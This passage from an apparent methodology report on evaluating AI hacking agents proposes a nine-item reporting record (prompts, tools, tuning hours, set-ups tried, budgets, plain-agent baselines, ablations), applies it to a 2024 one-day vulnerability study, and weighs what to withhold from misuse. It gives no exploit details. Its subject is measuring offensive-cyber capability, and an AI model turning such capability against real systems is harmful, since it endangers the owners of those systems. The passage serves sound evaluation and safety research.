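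McCaslin and colleagues propose a reporting standard developed with 23 experts. They wrote it for tests of chemical and biological knowledge but think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking. They ask for the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs, the uncertainty, human or other baselines, and results from ablations or other test conditions. The standard's summary checklist has no separate item for the hours people spent on the set-up, the number of set-ups they tried, or the tasks they saw while tuning. A company could complete the checklist and still leave readers unsure whether it had fitted the scaffold to the test.

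### A minimum record

Taken together, the checklists and the problems described in earlier sections suggest nine things that every study of a hacking agent should report.

| What to report | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Full prompts | The model had an idea that people had written into its instructions |
| Tools, and what each does by itself | The model wrote an exploit that a tool already contained |
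| Information supplied for each task | The model found a flaw that somebody had described to it |
| Hours spent on the set-up, and the expertise of the people who built it | Anyone with the model could quickly get the same result |
| Number of set-ups tried | The best of many scores is a typical score |
| Tasks seen during tuning | The agent will do as well on new targets |
| Budgets, including attempts, time, tokens and reasoning settings | One system is more skilled, when it only had more chances |
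| Score of a matched plain agent | The specialised scaffold produced the whole result |
| Ablations | The component that the researchers emphasise caused the success |

For the second item, a useful description states what each tool does and what the model still has to decide, such as which machine to attack or which exploit to use. A list of tool names is not enough. "Lateral movement tool" sounds as ordinary as "network scanner", but Incalmo's lateral movement tool chooses an exploit and runs it.

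The hours spent on tuning matter for comparing models as well as for judging what an attacker could do. Starace notes that METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on long tasks, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in one study and less on the others. Readers who know this can consider that those two models may have scored higher partly because they got more attention. Expertise matters too, because a professional penetration tester may put far more knowledge into a prompt in an hour than a student would.

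Researchers have to record the set-ups and the tuning tasks as they go, because they are unlikely to remember them accurately later. One line per change would be enough. For the library site, an entry might read: "Run 2: added 'Pay attention to numbers in web addresses' after reading the failed attempt on the booking task. Result: solved."

NAAIMES leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should put first. A log of changes costs almost nothing. A plain agent can also be cheap to run. Dhakal and colleagues paid about $28 to run Codex with GPT-5 through all 104 XBOW tasks. Ablations cost more because each one repeats the test. Researchers who can afford only one ablation should remove the help most likely to contain part of the solution, such as a vulnerability description or an exploit database.

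The record gives readers enough information to decide which claims the score supports. It doesn't give a percentage for the human share, and there may be no single correct one, as the earlier example with weak and strong models showed.

### The record for the 2024 one-day study

Fang and colleagues' study is a good test of the record because people still disagree about what its agent did. Entries are marked "Blank" where the paper gives no information.

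| Item | What the study reports |
|---|---|
| Full prompts | Length (1,056 tokens) and general style. The full text was available only on request |
| Tools | Web browser, terminal, code interpreter, file editor and web search. No logs show what the agent found online |
| Information for each task | The CVE description, or the name of the attack in the case of ACIDRain. The paper gives no complete list of other details supplied |
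| Hours and expertise | Blank |
| Set-ups tried | Blank |
| Tasks seen during tuning | Blank |
| Budgets | Five attempts per flaw, with average steps and costs. No limit on steps or time appears in Happe and Cito's table |
| Matched plain agent | None, though the scaffold was itself small. The baselines were ZAP and Metasploit |
| Ablations | One, which removed the description. None for web search or the detailed prompt |

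The three blank items all concern how the researchers developed the set-up. They may have written the prompt once, before looking at any of the 15 flaws, or revised it many times after watching GPT-4 fail on them, and the published result would look the same either way. Readers therefore can't rule out that the researchers tuned the prompt to the flaws, though the blanks are not evidence that they did.

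The gap in the entry for tools matters just as much, because it leaves Rohlf's objection about copied exploits unresolved.

The study was no more secretive than most studies of its time. It tested ten models, compared with a median of three in Happe and Cito's review, and its five runs matched the review's median. The researchers also identified the flaws clearly enough for others to rebuild the tests. Their one ablation was very informative, and most of the later debate about the study depends on it.

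### What researchers can keep private

Researchers have good reasons not to publish everything, because criminals read this research, as the FortiGate attacker's plans showed. But *model evals for dangerous capabilities* argues that publishing evaluation methods lets outsiders check them and suggest improvements, and lets other companies adopt them.

Most of the record can be published with little risk of misuse. An attacker gains very little from learning that a team worked for 200 hours, tried 12 prompts and tuned them on 30 tasks. Scores from a plain agent and from ablations might help an attacker decide which kind of component to build, but the attacker would still have to build it. The serious risk comes from publishing the full prompts, the tools' code and the task-specific information. Fear of misuse could therefore explain why Fang and colleagues did not print their prompt, but not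 why they left out how many prompts they tried.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving dangerous details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that party. In a hacking study, the reviewer would need the prompts, tool code, exploit database, change log and complete transcripts. To be useful, the statement would need to answer specific questions, such as whether any prompt names a flaw in the test, how many successful runs used a ready-made exploit, and whether people changed the set-up after seeing the final tasks. Readers would learn very little from a statement that the reviewer "examined the methodology". The reviewer could also run the agent on new tasks and publish the score.

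This is better than offering the material on request, as Fang and colleagues did. The person who requests it may be satisfied, but other readers don't learn what that person found. The researchers also decide who is trustworthy enough to see it.

Researchers can summarise material that is sensitive only in its details. They could report that an exploit database holds nine exploits, that all nine match flaws in the benchmark, and that the code chooses among them, without printing the exploits themselves. For a withheld prompt, they could describe each instruction and mark those they added after a failure. A summary can still mislead, because the researchers choose the wording. "General advice on web security" could describe a list of 40 common flaws or only the four that occur in the test.

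Researchers can also publish a fingerprint of a withheld file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Gringras and Salahshoor list fingerprints for some of the prompts they used to extract data from papers. In a hacking study, a reviewer could use a fingerprint to confirm months later that the prompt on file is the one the researchers registered, although readers can't learn the prompt's contents from it.

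Apart from the risk of misuse, evaluators sometimes keep the final test set private because future models may learn published tasks in training. As a partial alternative, Happe and Cito suggest changing names, passwords and file paths each time someone sets up the test, and including marker text that helps reveal whether a model has seen the test in training. Changing these details prevents a model from reusing a memorised password, but the model could still have learned which kind of attack works.

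Readers can conclude less when researchers withhold details of the help they gave. Without the prompts, readers can't check whether the model or the researchers had the decisive idea. Without the information supplied for each task, they can't tell whether the model found the flaw or only exploited it, and without the transcripts, they can't tell an original exploit from a copied one. A reviewer's statement about the withheld material can answer some of these questions for readers who trust the reviewer. If there is no such statement, a captured flag is still evidence that the whole system worked on those tasks, but the researchers should not claim that the model solved them alone.
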